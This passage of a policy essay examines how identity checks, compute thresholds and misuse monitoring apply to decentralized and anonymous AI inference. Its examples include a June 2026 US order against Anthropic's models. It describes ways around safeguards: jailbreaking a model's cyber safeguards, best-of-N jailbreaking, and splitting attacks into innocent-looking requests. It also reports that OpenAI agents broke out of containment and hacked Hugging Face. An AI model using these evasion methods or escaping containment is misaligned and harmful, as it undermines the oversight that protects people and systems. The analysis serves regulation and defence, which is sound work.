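Checking the machines' owners takes much less work, because each owner has to pass the check only once. Darkbloom already reserves the right to demand proof of identity before it pays an owner. A hobbyist would spend a few minutes on this and give up some privacy. Investigators could then find the machine that handled a request, though its owner usually couldn't tell them who had sent it. But this works only if somebody decides which machines can join the network, and nobody does that for the open Ollama servers.

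A coordinator that requires accounts can identify its users and spread the cost of each check over everything the customer buys. If Darkbloom had to check its users, a hobbyist would bear the cost only indirectly, through a larger fee or fewer customers. COCOON's proxies see only a network address and a wallet, although a law could require them to ask for more. PlanetServe's committee already registers every user, so it could ask for a passport at the same time, but it still shouldn't be able to tell investigators who sent a particular request. Petals has no coordinator that could check users.

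Resellers hide users even when every company in the chain obeys the rules. A data center that checks its customer may find Venice, which is open about its identity, but not the people using Venice, who can pay from a wallet without an account. Egan and Heim anticipated a version of this problem and suggested that providers look into anyone who sublets compute from a customer. For inference, the reseller would have to take on this duty. Venice could identify its users, but it would have to give up the accountless payments that attract some of them. A hobbyist reselling access to one machine couldn't afford the checks, like the owner described above.

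That leaves the token exchange, which often knows its customers' names because money-transmission law treats it somewhat like a bank. It can identify who bought tokens but not what they asked a model, and a payment system such as zkAPI breaks the link between buyers and their requests. A hobbyist who earns tokens by lending the network a machine would have to pass the exchange's identity check once to turn them into dollars, but could spend them on requests without using an exchange or showing identification.

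An identity rule is therefore easiest to apply to a network with a company at its center, and a government could give that company other orders too. A strict rule might also drive users away from such companies. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, the most privacy-conscious customers would move to countries with looser rules.

### Closed models and borrowed accounts

KYC should work best for closed models, because every request goes through the developer's servers. Some developers already choose which customers can use their models for sensitive work. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards. It gave a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense.

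Vetting a few dozen organizations is much easier than vetting millions of people. An identity check also establishes only who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. Lu cites industry groups that had warned the Commerce Department that people could lie, use stolen documents, hide behind shell companies or buy access to accounts that others had verified. To sell access to an AI model, an account holder only has to share a password or run a relay that forwards strangers' prompts. The developer then sees one customer, under a real name, whose prompts cover unusually varied topics. The buyer is hidden from the developer but has to trust the seller, who may be able to read everything. In Moore's test, some of the resellers who handled prompts tried to use logins contained in them.

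Large customers may also get past the checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of *distilling* their models, which means training its own models on their answers. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. If the accusations are true, account checks failed to stop a large company making huge numbers of requests, the kind of customer KYC should catch most easily. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so abilities copied from a closed model can end up in one that anybody can run without an account.

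### The order of June 2026

A US government order in June tested identity checks at a closed developer more abruptly. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after releasing its new models, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off access for everyone because the order took effect at once and it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time."

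The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Checking the passports of Fable 5's users would therefore have done very little to restrict access to that particular ability.

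On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

In its alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Dean Ball, a former White House official who worked on the administration's AI plan, told users to expect to have to prove their citizenship.

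Supporters of decentralized AI saw an opportunity. The Block's *Venice and Morpheus tokens climb as US ban on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Venice's token rose about 14 percent within a day. Venice's founder, Erik Voorhees, responded to the prospect of citizenship checks by saying, "There's a reason we built Venice." The token of Morpheus, a network that rewards people for contributing compute, rose about 21 percent, but on less than $300,000 of trading.

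Token prices reflect what traders expect, which may have little to do with how many people use a service. On July 1, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Venice's own figures of more than 3.5 million registered users and 1.3 trillion tokens a month. Without a figure from before the order, we can't tell how many users the order brought. The volume is also modest, at about 43 billion tokens a day, less than 0.2 percent of what OpenRouter handles now.

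Chinese models were a bigger alternative, and many users had switched to them before the order, which may have strengthened the trend. The four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order all came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026).

The sales pitch for "permissionless" AI also had a weakness, because no decentralized network could offer Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic had never published. The Block noted that Venice's open models were less powerful in tests.

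### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies monitor their customers. Lu's article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* is about monitoring AI training, but much of its reasoning also applies to inference.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't cover a cloud company that inspects files for its own reasons, but the company can become the government's agent if the law makes it search. Courts have addressed this distinction mostly in cases about child abuse images. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not an agent, because the law required it to report the images it found but not to look for them. Lu thinks the 2024 cloud proposal would have passed this test, since it required providers to report only what they knew. A law that required providers to search customers'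 data might fail it.

The amendment also protects only information that people can reasonably expect to stay private. Under the *third-party doctrine*, this generally excludes information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to dialed telephone numbers in 1979, and lower courts have since applied it to IP addresses. Lu therefore expects that the government could obtain records of payments and total compute use, but encrypted content would remain protected.

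The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagreed about encryption in a 2001 article, comparing it to writing in code or a foreign language, which had never given a text constitutional protection. Other scholars reply that encryption is more like a lock, because outsiders can learn a language but can't guess a good key. Lu sides with them, pointing out that the Supreme Court has protected digital data more strongly since Kerr's article. For example, the police now need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested.

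The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. The government can usually require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the requirement serves a substantial public interest and the burden isn't excessive. Lu expects names, payment details and hours of compute to qualify. Requiring a provider to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks is legally riskier, because the answer is partly an opinion.

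Lu's strongest objection is to making providers write software that decrypts their customers' data. Courts have treated some computer code as speech. Apple and the FBI fought over this in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before a court settled the question. Some scholars argue that code that only performs a function isn't speech. Lu answers that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, and that a back door affecting every customer would be far too broad to survive in court.

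KYC fares much better than decryption under this analysis, but the analysis relies heavily on large cloud firms already collecting names and usage data for billing. An anonymous network may have no such records. If its users haven't given anyone their names, the third-party doctrine has nothing to apply to, and the government would have to order the operator to start collecting them. Banks have had such a duty for decades, and a company like Venice could probably bear it. A court might view the duty differently for the hobbyist above, whose identity checks would cost about 500 times what the machine earns.

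### Proof of vetting without a name

*Anonymous credentials* might reconcile KYC with privacy. They work much like zkAPI's proof of payment, except that users prove they are on a list of people who have passed an identity check. An issuer checks a person's documents once and signs a credential tied to a secret key on that person's device. The device can then produce a new zero-knowledge proof for each session. The proof shows the AI service that somebody vetted the user, without revealing to the issuer which services the user visits.

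A credential could also prove a single fact, such as citizenship. With such a system, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in June without collecting a passport from every user. A more specific credential, such as one for security researchers, offers less anonymity because fewer people hold it.

The issuer could be a government, a bank or a specialized identity company. If a network accepts only one issuer, that issuer can shut out anyone it dislikes, which is a serious problem for a dissident whose government runs it. Accepting many issuers avoids this, but then customers can go to the one with the weakest checks. An issuer that vets people only for anonymous AI also ends up with a list of everyone who wanted it. A general digital identity card would be safer in this respect, because holding one reveals nothing about what the holder plans to do.

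Revoking a credential is easy when the issuer knows whose it is. If a person appears on a sanctions list, the issuer removes their entry and later proofs fail. It is harder when a service catches an anonymous user asking for help with an attack, because the service doesn't know which credential to cancel. Designers can make each credential produce a fixed code at each service, so that the service can block that code. But the code also links all of that user's requests, which makes it easier to work out who they are. Changing the code every month means requests can be linked only within that month, but it also lets a banned user return the next month. Another option is to let a trustee reveal the name under a court order, but the user's anonymity then depends on the trustee. All of these responses to misuse require the service to recognize it, which it usually can't do if the prompts are confidential.

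People can also lend or sell their credentials, just as they sell accounts. Limiting the number of requests per credential would help somewhat, though it would hinder one person working alone more than a large company. If each credential allowed 1,000 requests a day, a large company that wanted 10 million answers within 30 days would need 334 credentials, which it could get by paying its staff to lend theirs.

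A service that wants to stay on good terms with regulators might accept these drawbacks, because credentials would let it screen customers without storing documents that thieves could steal. Even developers who dislike regulation might use credentials against spammers who pose as thousands of users, though requiring a deposit also deters such spam and doesn't involve an issuer. Otherwise, developers who build a network to avoid identity checks have little reason to require credentials. If the software is open source and they add a check under legal pressure, somebody else can publish a version without it. A government would need leverage over something the network can't do without, such as its payments, its hardware or the companies that host its machines.

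## Compute thresholds when the compute is spent on inference

To apply a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know only who trained the model and how much compute that took, so hiding the model's users should not weaken the threshold. Premise 4, however, is that anonymous networks defeat thresholds too. Current laws give this premise some support, because they apply mainly to developers and mostly ignore whoever runs the finished model.

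### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Most similar laws use 10^26.

| Law | Training compute | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model) | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
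| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Public transparency report, incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Risk management plan, measures to protect users | In force since January 22, 2026 |
| US order of 2023 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |

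In California, the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. New York copied both figures, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the state exempts universities doing academic research. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

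All the thresholds in the table count training compute. The EU counts some inference, since the AI Act's recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but answering a user's request adds nothing to the total. South Korea comes closest to covering hosts. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the duties there as falling on "operators", which may include a company that serves someone else's model. But the duties apply only if the model passed 10^26 FLOP in training.

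Politicians and companies disagree about where to set the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the European Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

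The same argument is under way in the United States, where David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models near 10^27 FLOP and warned about costs for smaller developers.

### What happens when the weights are public

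A developer can't escape a training threshold by releasing a model onto an anonymous network, because the duties arise from compute the developer has already used and apply wherever the model runs. California requires the transparency report at or before deployment. The EU exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model counts as a systemic risk.

Someone who downloads the weights and serves them unchanged has none of these duties in the EU or California, and someone who modifies them usually has none either. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. One H100 chip running at 30 percent of its peak speed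 would need more than 1,300 years to do that much computation, and removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of it.

The developer's duties also become harder to carry out after a model is released. A company can't report an incident on a stranger's machine if it never hears about it, and even incidents it knows about may not have to be reported. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that California said this didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

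Recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would go further, setting baseline standards for all AI companies and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A developer could obey such an order on its own servers but not on the machines of people who have downloaded the weights.

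Many open models may not reach the thresholds in the table. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model forward and four to work out how to adjust it. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion per token, so it would reach the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens and California's after 160 trillion. Large open models whose developers published their token counts in 2025 used roughly 15 to 40 trillion. If K3 used a similar number, its initial training was near or above the EU's threshold but well below California's. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below both. GPT-5, a leading closed model when OpenAI released it in 2025, was also below California's threshold, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, according to figures that Rahman cites from Epoch AI.

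### How inference buys capability

A developer can make a model more capable by training it longer, but users can also get better answers by letting the finished model use more compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning or repeatedly revises its answer. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and someone picks the best or most common answer.

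The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of at least one success in 14 attempts, and a 99.4 percent chance in 100. Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding and someone can recognize the right answer. An attacker can test an exploit by running it on a practice machine, but has no equally easy test for a weapon design. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem once may misunderstand it every time.

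Repeated attempts suit decentralized networks especially well, because a hundred home computers that each hold a whole copy of a small model can each make an attempt without exchanging data. Long chains of reasoning suit these networks less well, because models split between homes are very slow. By making many attempts, a decentralized network can make up for some of the weakness of small models on problems whose answers are easy to check.

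The returns diminish, though. Experiments have found that accuracy rises linearly as compute grows exponentially, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory reproduces this pattern. If ten times the compute adds five percentage points, the next five points take a hundred times the original amount. An attacker with one target can often afford that, while a company answering millions of questions rarely can. A hundred attempts would cost $119 at AISI's price of $1.19 for a 100-million-token attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

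### Loophole or first filter

Critics of training thresholds see this as a basic flaw. Ansari reports that Hooker calls the thresholds shortsighted, because the link between training compute and risk is unstable and much depends on how people use a model. More compute doesn't always mean more risk, in her view. Pistillo and Villalobos, also according to Ansari, list four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold:

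- fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model into a larger one
- using far more compute at inference than would normally be economical.

Lawmakers can address some of this by counting compute more carefully. New York, for example, adds together the compute used for the original training run and any later modifications. This does not address the fourth method, which requires no extra training. Ansari gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference at inference. The same exchange rate may not apply to every capability.

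More efficient training also weakens a fixed threshold. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would take 10^25 in about 15 to 40 months. Raising the threshold to keep up with frontier models, as France and Germany wanted, would leave more of these later models outside the law, including many that people could run on their own machines.

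Defenders reply that a threshold is only meant for identifying which models deserve a closer look. Ansari reports that a later paper by Pistillo and others supports thresholds on this basis, alongside capability tests and monitoring after release. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists criteria for the state's regular review of its definitions, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does fairly well on all three, but future inference compute does badly on the first because nobody knows during training how heavily people will use a model.

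The Commission can also correct the EU's filter by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above the threshold. A training threshold therefore still works reasonably well for finding the largest developers and holding them accountable, but it does much less to make misuse harder.

### Could a law count inference instead?

If a government set an inference threshold at the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to choose a period over which to count the compute, such as a year, because inference, unlike a training run, continues for as long as people use the model. It would also have to decide whether to count compute per user, per host or per model.

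DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that is 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The true figure is higher for long texts, because relating each token to all the earlier ones takes extra computation. The table uses the 7.4 × 10^10 figure to estimate the compute for different amounts of use.

| Use | Tokens | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long harmful session | 1 million | 7.4 × 10^16 | 1 in 135 million |
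| One attack at AISI's limit | 100 million | 7.4 × 10^18 | 1 in 1.35 million |
| Copying a model's abilities from 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens | 10 billion | 7.4 × 10^20 | 1 in 13,500 |
| All OpenRouter traffic for a day | 25 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 | About a fifth |
| All TEE hosts on OpenRouter for a year, at their highest estimated volume | 46 trillion | 3.4 × 10^24 | About a third |

A user would have to generate about 135 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is more than five days of OpenRouter's total traffic. Every attacker in the table would therefore fall below a per-user threshold by a factor of thousands or millions. Even if the law treated all 23,000 persistent open Ollama hosts as one, they would need about ten years to reach the threshold, with each running a 14-billion-parameter model at 50 tokens a second without a break.

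Lowering the threshold far enough to catch one attacker would also catch a huge number of ordinary users. One day of OpenRouter's traffic equals 250,000 attacks at AISI's limit, and almost all of it is presumably harmless. A programmer who leaves several coding agents running could easily use 100 million tokens in a month. The attacker could stay below any such limit by splitting the work between accounts or networks. Banks call this *structuring* when a customer splits a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Inference is especially easy to split because separate requests don't need to communicate.

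A threshold for hosts makes more sense. At 10^24 FLOP a year, it would cover a company that processes about 37 billion tokens a day with a model like DeepSeek-V3. Venice, at 43 billion, would be just above the threshold if its average model were that size. The law could then exempt hobbyists and require large hosts to report serious incidents, for example. Hosts could still measure their usage if the tokens were encrypted, because they can count tokens without reading them, and most already do so for billing. But the threshold would mainly cover companies that a regulator could find anyway.

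To apply a compute threshold to a decentralized network, somebody has to add up the work of many machines. Darkbloom's coordinator could do this for the whole network and for each customer. A regulator might estimate COCOON's total from the payments on its public ledger. But if payments are unlinkable, nobody can work out one customer's share, and if the network keeps no common accounts, each owner can count only their own machine's work. Premise 4 is therefore correct about thresholds for anonymous users, but wrong about thresholds for developers and for hosts that keep records.

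### Splitting up the training run

Thresholds for developers work only if regulators can find out about the training. Large data centers are hard to hide, but a developer might divide a training run among many smaller sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of multi-site training. In *distributed* training, one organization coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In *decentralized* training, many contributors supply the machines and no central party is in charge. Both have become more practical because newer methods reduce how often the machines must exchange data, sometimes by a factor of 500.

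Rahman simulated a wealthy developer who wants to train a model in secret and keeps each site too small to require registration. The simulation tested a proposed international agreement that would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and ban training above 10^24 FLOP. This registration limit is much stricter than the revoked US order, which had required reports on very large clusters. The unregistered hardware needed to reach 10^24 FLOP cost about $1.6 million. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP cost about $31 million, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP cost $3.8 billion.

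The models would be worse than ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute, because small sites' limited memory and slow connections make training less efficient. Rahman estimates that the $31 million project would produce a model as good as an ordinary run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The $3.8 billion project would cross California's threshold but only match an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's.

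These simulated results go far beyond what anyone has tried. The largest published run using these methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and may be willing to keep the project secret for up to two years. However, the methods are improving, and Covenant-72B did better than some of the simulation's original assumptions. The two cheaper results look more reliable than the $3.8 billion one, which depends on a much longer extrapolation.

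To make such projects harder, Rahman recommends that governments:

- register clusters by memory as well as speed, which would raise the cost of a secret 10^25 FLOP run by about half
- reward whistleblowers, since running many sites takes many employees who might talk
- inspect suspicious sites at short notice, as the United States and Russia did with each other's nuclear facilities
- look for large hardware purchases split into small ones.

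He also favors a registry of chips and their locations, but advises against limiting internet speeds or monitoring traffic, because speed limits would burden everyone and developers could disguise their traffic. Whistleblowing and a chip registry should work well against companies, but less well against governments that run such projects themselves.

A private buyer would struggle to hide $3.8 billion of chips, but $1.6 million is an ordinary purchase for many companies. Rahman's remedies are thus more convincing at the frontier than at 10^24 FLOP. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines apply basic duties, such as documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, to general-purpose models from about 10^23 FLOP. The heavier safety duties in the table start at 10^25 FLOP or more, so a developer training a model with 10^24 FLOP today has little reason to hide.

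Kryś and colleagues are more cautious about how far these methods will spread. When they wrote, startups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, but those models scored lower on tests than other models of their size. No project had removed central control completely. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt the same methods and still have far more chips. The new methods change where developers can use compute without reducing how much they need, so Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips will remain useful.

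They also note that the later stages of training, which improve an existing model's skills, suit scattered machines particularly well. Volunteers would therefore find it easier to improve an open model than to train one from scratch. Under the EU's one-third rule, they would usually have no obligations to the regulator for doing so.

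## Misuse monitoring when the provider cannot read the prompts

Misuse monitoring examines what people ask and what the model answers, so it can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which identity checks and compute thresholds can't do. According to premise 4, this takes someone who knows the content, so a network that hides prompts from its operators should defeat it. Premise 4 got a practical test in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering customers systems meant to catch misuse without letting the companies' own staff read the prompts.

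### What each kind of monitoring needs

The simplest check is a *classifier*, usually a small model that scores each request and answer for signs of harm. The company blocks anything above a set score. A classifier has to read the text, but it can discard the text right after scoring it, and it works equally well on anonymous users.

Classifiers make mistakes, though, and attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 belongs to an attack, and a classifier catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, it would flag 95 that belong to attacks and about 10,000 that don't. A company can refuse every flagged request, but it needs more evidence before it closes anyone's account.

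Attackers can also keep trying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation independently has a 1 percent chance of getting past a classifier, at least one of 300 will get through 95 percent of the time. Real variations resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower. A company can easily notice 300 near-copies of one question if it keeps prompts for a few weeks, but not if it deletes each prompt after answering it.

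Some attacks consist entirely of requests that look innocent on their own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Many system administrators might ask either question. The combination is suspicious only if the same person asked both, so the AI provider needs to link conversations to a persistent account, though not necessarily to a real name.

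| Method | Needs stored text | Needs a stable identity |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a single request | No | No |
| Search for near-copies of a prompt | Yes, or a stored summary | No |
| Search for patterns in one user's requests | Yes, or a stored summary | Yes |
| Search for accounts that work together | Yes, or a stored summary | Yes, plus clues that link the accounts |
| Human review | Yes, at least for flagged requests | No |
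| Account ban | No | Yes, and one that is hard to replace |

A host that serves anonymous users through a system such as zkAPI can still use methods that don't require knowing who the user is. It loses most methods that depend on identity, unless it can at least destroy a user's deposit.

The laboratories' published cases show why they want to check more than individual requests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. That November, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets. The group had split its attack into small tasks and told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified.

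More recently, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of it involved business customers' stolen logins, which are hard to detect without watching for unusual behavior over time. Such reports cover only the misuse a company noticed, so they don't show how much it missed.

### The dispute over 30 days of prompts

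Many of Anthropic's business customers had contracts for zero data retention. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended this option for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and any future model of similar ability. It would now keep all prompts and answers from those models for 30 days, including those from customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans.

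By default, no employee could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged any of it, a small group of approved reviewers could open the flagged text, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because that would have exposed its secret questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the company if competitors didn't adopt it too, but still considered retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

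OpenAI chose not to follow and promised to keep zero retention for its most capable models in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a softer scheme for businesses, which entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 with no retention, temporarily giving up for them a safeguard it had just called essential.

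### Who keeps the text and who gets the alert

Private Safety Processing works roughly as follows:

1. The customer sends requests to the model, and OpenAI's existing filters check each one separately.
2. The text stays on storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on its own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
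3. Automated software reads related conversations together and looks for patterns of misuse.
4. If the software finds one, OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the customer, who can share the text to appeal the decision.

OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. US law requires it to report such material, so it keeps those images for its staff to review.

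Anthropic's scheme can also leave the text in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen logins and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the window is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the window's length affects what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out.

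This arrangement should suit a bank that wants to catch a thief using a stolen login or an employee misusing one. But if the customer is the attacker, the alert goes to the attacker. OpenAI's design works better against a dishonest customer because OpenAI also gets a signal and can close the account, though it has to act on little evidence. A label such as "cyberattack, high severity" doesn't let OpenAI's staff distinguish a criminal from a security firm testing a client's network, and an honest firm may have to hand over confidential text to show that its work is legitimate.

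In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compares OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's June rule and says the two companies disagree about where the evidence should be kept. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. He also notes that no system can detect behavior over time without storing something. So under zero retention in these schemes, the AI company keeps no readable text, but someone else may still keep it.

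### What outsiders cannot check

Both companies emphasize that their employees can't read the prompts, but their software needs the decrypted text to search it for attacks. When the companies announced these schemes, neither explained exactly how the software would access text stored under a customer's keys. Neither had published an independent audit or its criteria for deciding what is unsafe, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* observed.

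On November 25, OpenAI began testing *private inference* with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted outside isolated hardware whose security others can verify, and that Private Safety Processing runs alongside private inference. If this works as intended, no OpenAI engineer can read a prompt while the model is answering it. The misuse check must also run in protected hardware, because OpenAI could otherwise read the prompts during the check.

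Attestation could show customers that the filter sends out only a label, and show a regulator that the filter is running. But a fingerprint is informative only if someone can examine the software behind it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open system of this kind, criticizes Google's Private AI Compute because its code is closed and Google offers no copy of the program to inspect, and criticizes a paper by Anthropic for giving only a high-level overview. It is much more positive about Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which already serves Apple's own AI features.

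Misuse filters are harder to make public than the rest of the system. If a company publishes its filter, attackers can privately test prompts against it until one passes. The company could show the filter only to selected auditors, but then everyone else has to trust the auditors.

Filters also change often. In June, Anthropic trained a new one less than three weeks after the government ordered it to suspend access to its new models. Every change alters the software's fingerprint, so somebody has to approve the software again. In a conference talk, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, includes software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post sympathetic to the technology, lists abuse-monitoring systems and hardware makers among what users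 still have to trust.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. A company can check content that no person reads and act on the result. But these schemes all involve a company that wants to catch misuse and can suspend its customers' accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI offers its version to eligible business customers but not to users of the consumer ChatGPT plans, to whom zero retention never applied. Anonymous users are even less like the customers these schemes are designed for.

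### Could a decentralized network require a filter on every machine?

Most of the parts needed for this kind of monitoring already exist. OpenAI has released two open-weight models that classify harmful content, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They apply whatever written policy a developer gives them, and anyone may use or modify them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up about 10 GB, less than 1 percent of what Kimi K3 needs.

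Some networks also control which software their machines run. OpenGradient, a decentralized AI network, keeps a list of approved machines on a blockchain and validates each machine's attestation before adding it (OpenGradient's *Private inference*). Chutes, an inference service built on Bittensor, documents a similar step called signed-image admission (Chutes' *Private AI inference*). A network could include a filter in the approved software and refuse any machine that lacks it. The filter would read the prompt inside the TEE and block it if necessary, without showing it to anyone.

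A misuse filter would work only on machines with a trusted execution environment (TEE), which most home computers lack. An owner without one could delete the filter. Sending forbidden test prompts at random times might catch some of these owners, because they couldn't tell a test from an anonymous user's request. Somebody would still have to send the tests and expel the owners who fail.

When a model is split between machines, as in a Petals chain, the machines receive only vectors, so an ordinary text filter won't work on them. The filter could run on the user's computer, but the user could remove it. The machines could instead reconstruct the prompt with one of the attacks described earlier, but that would violate the user's privacy.

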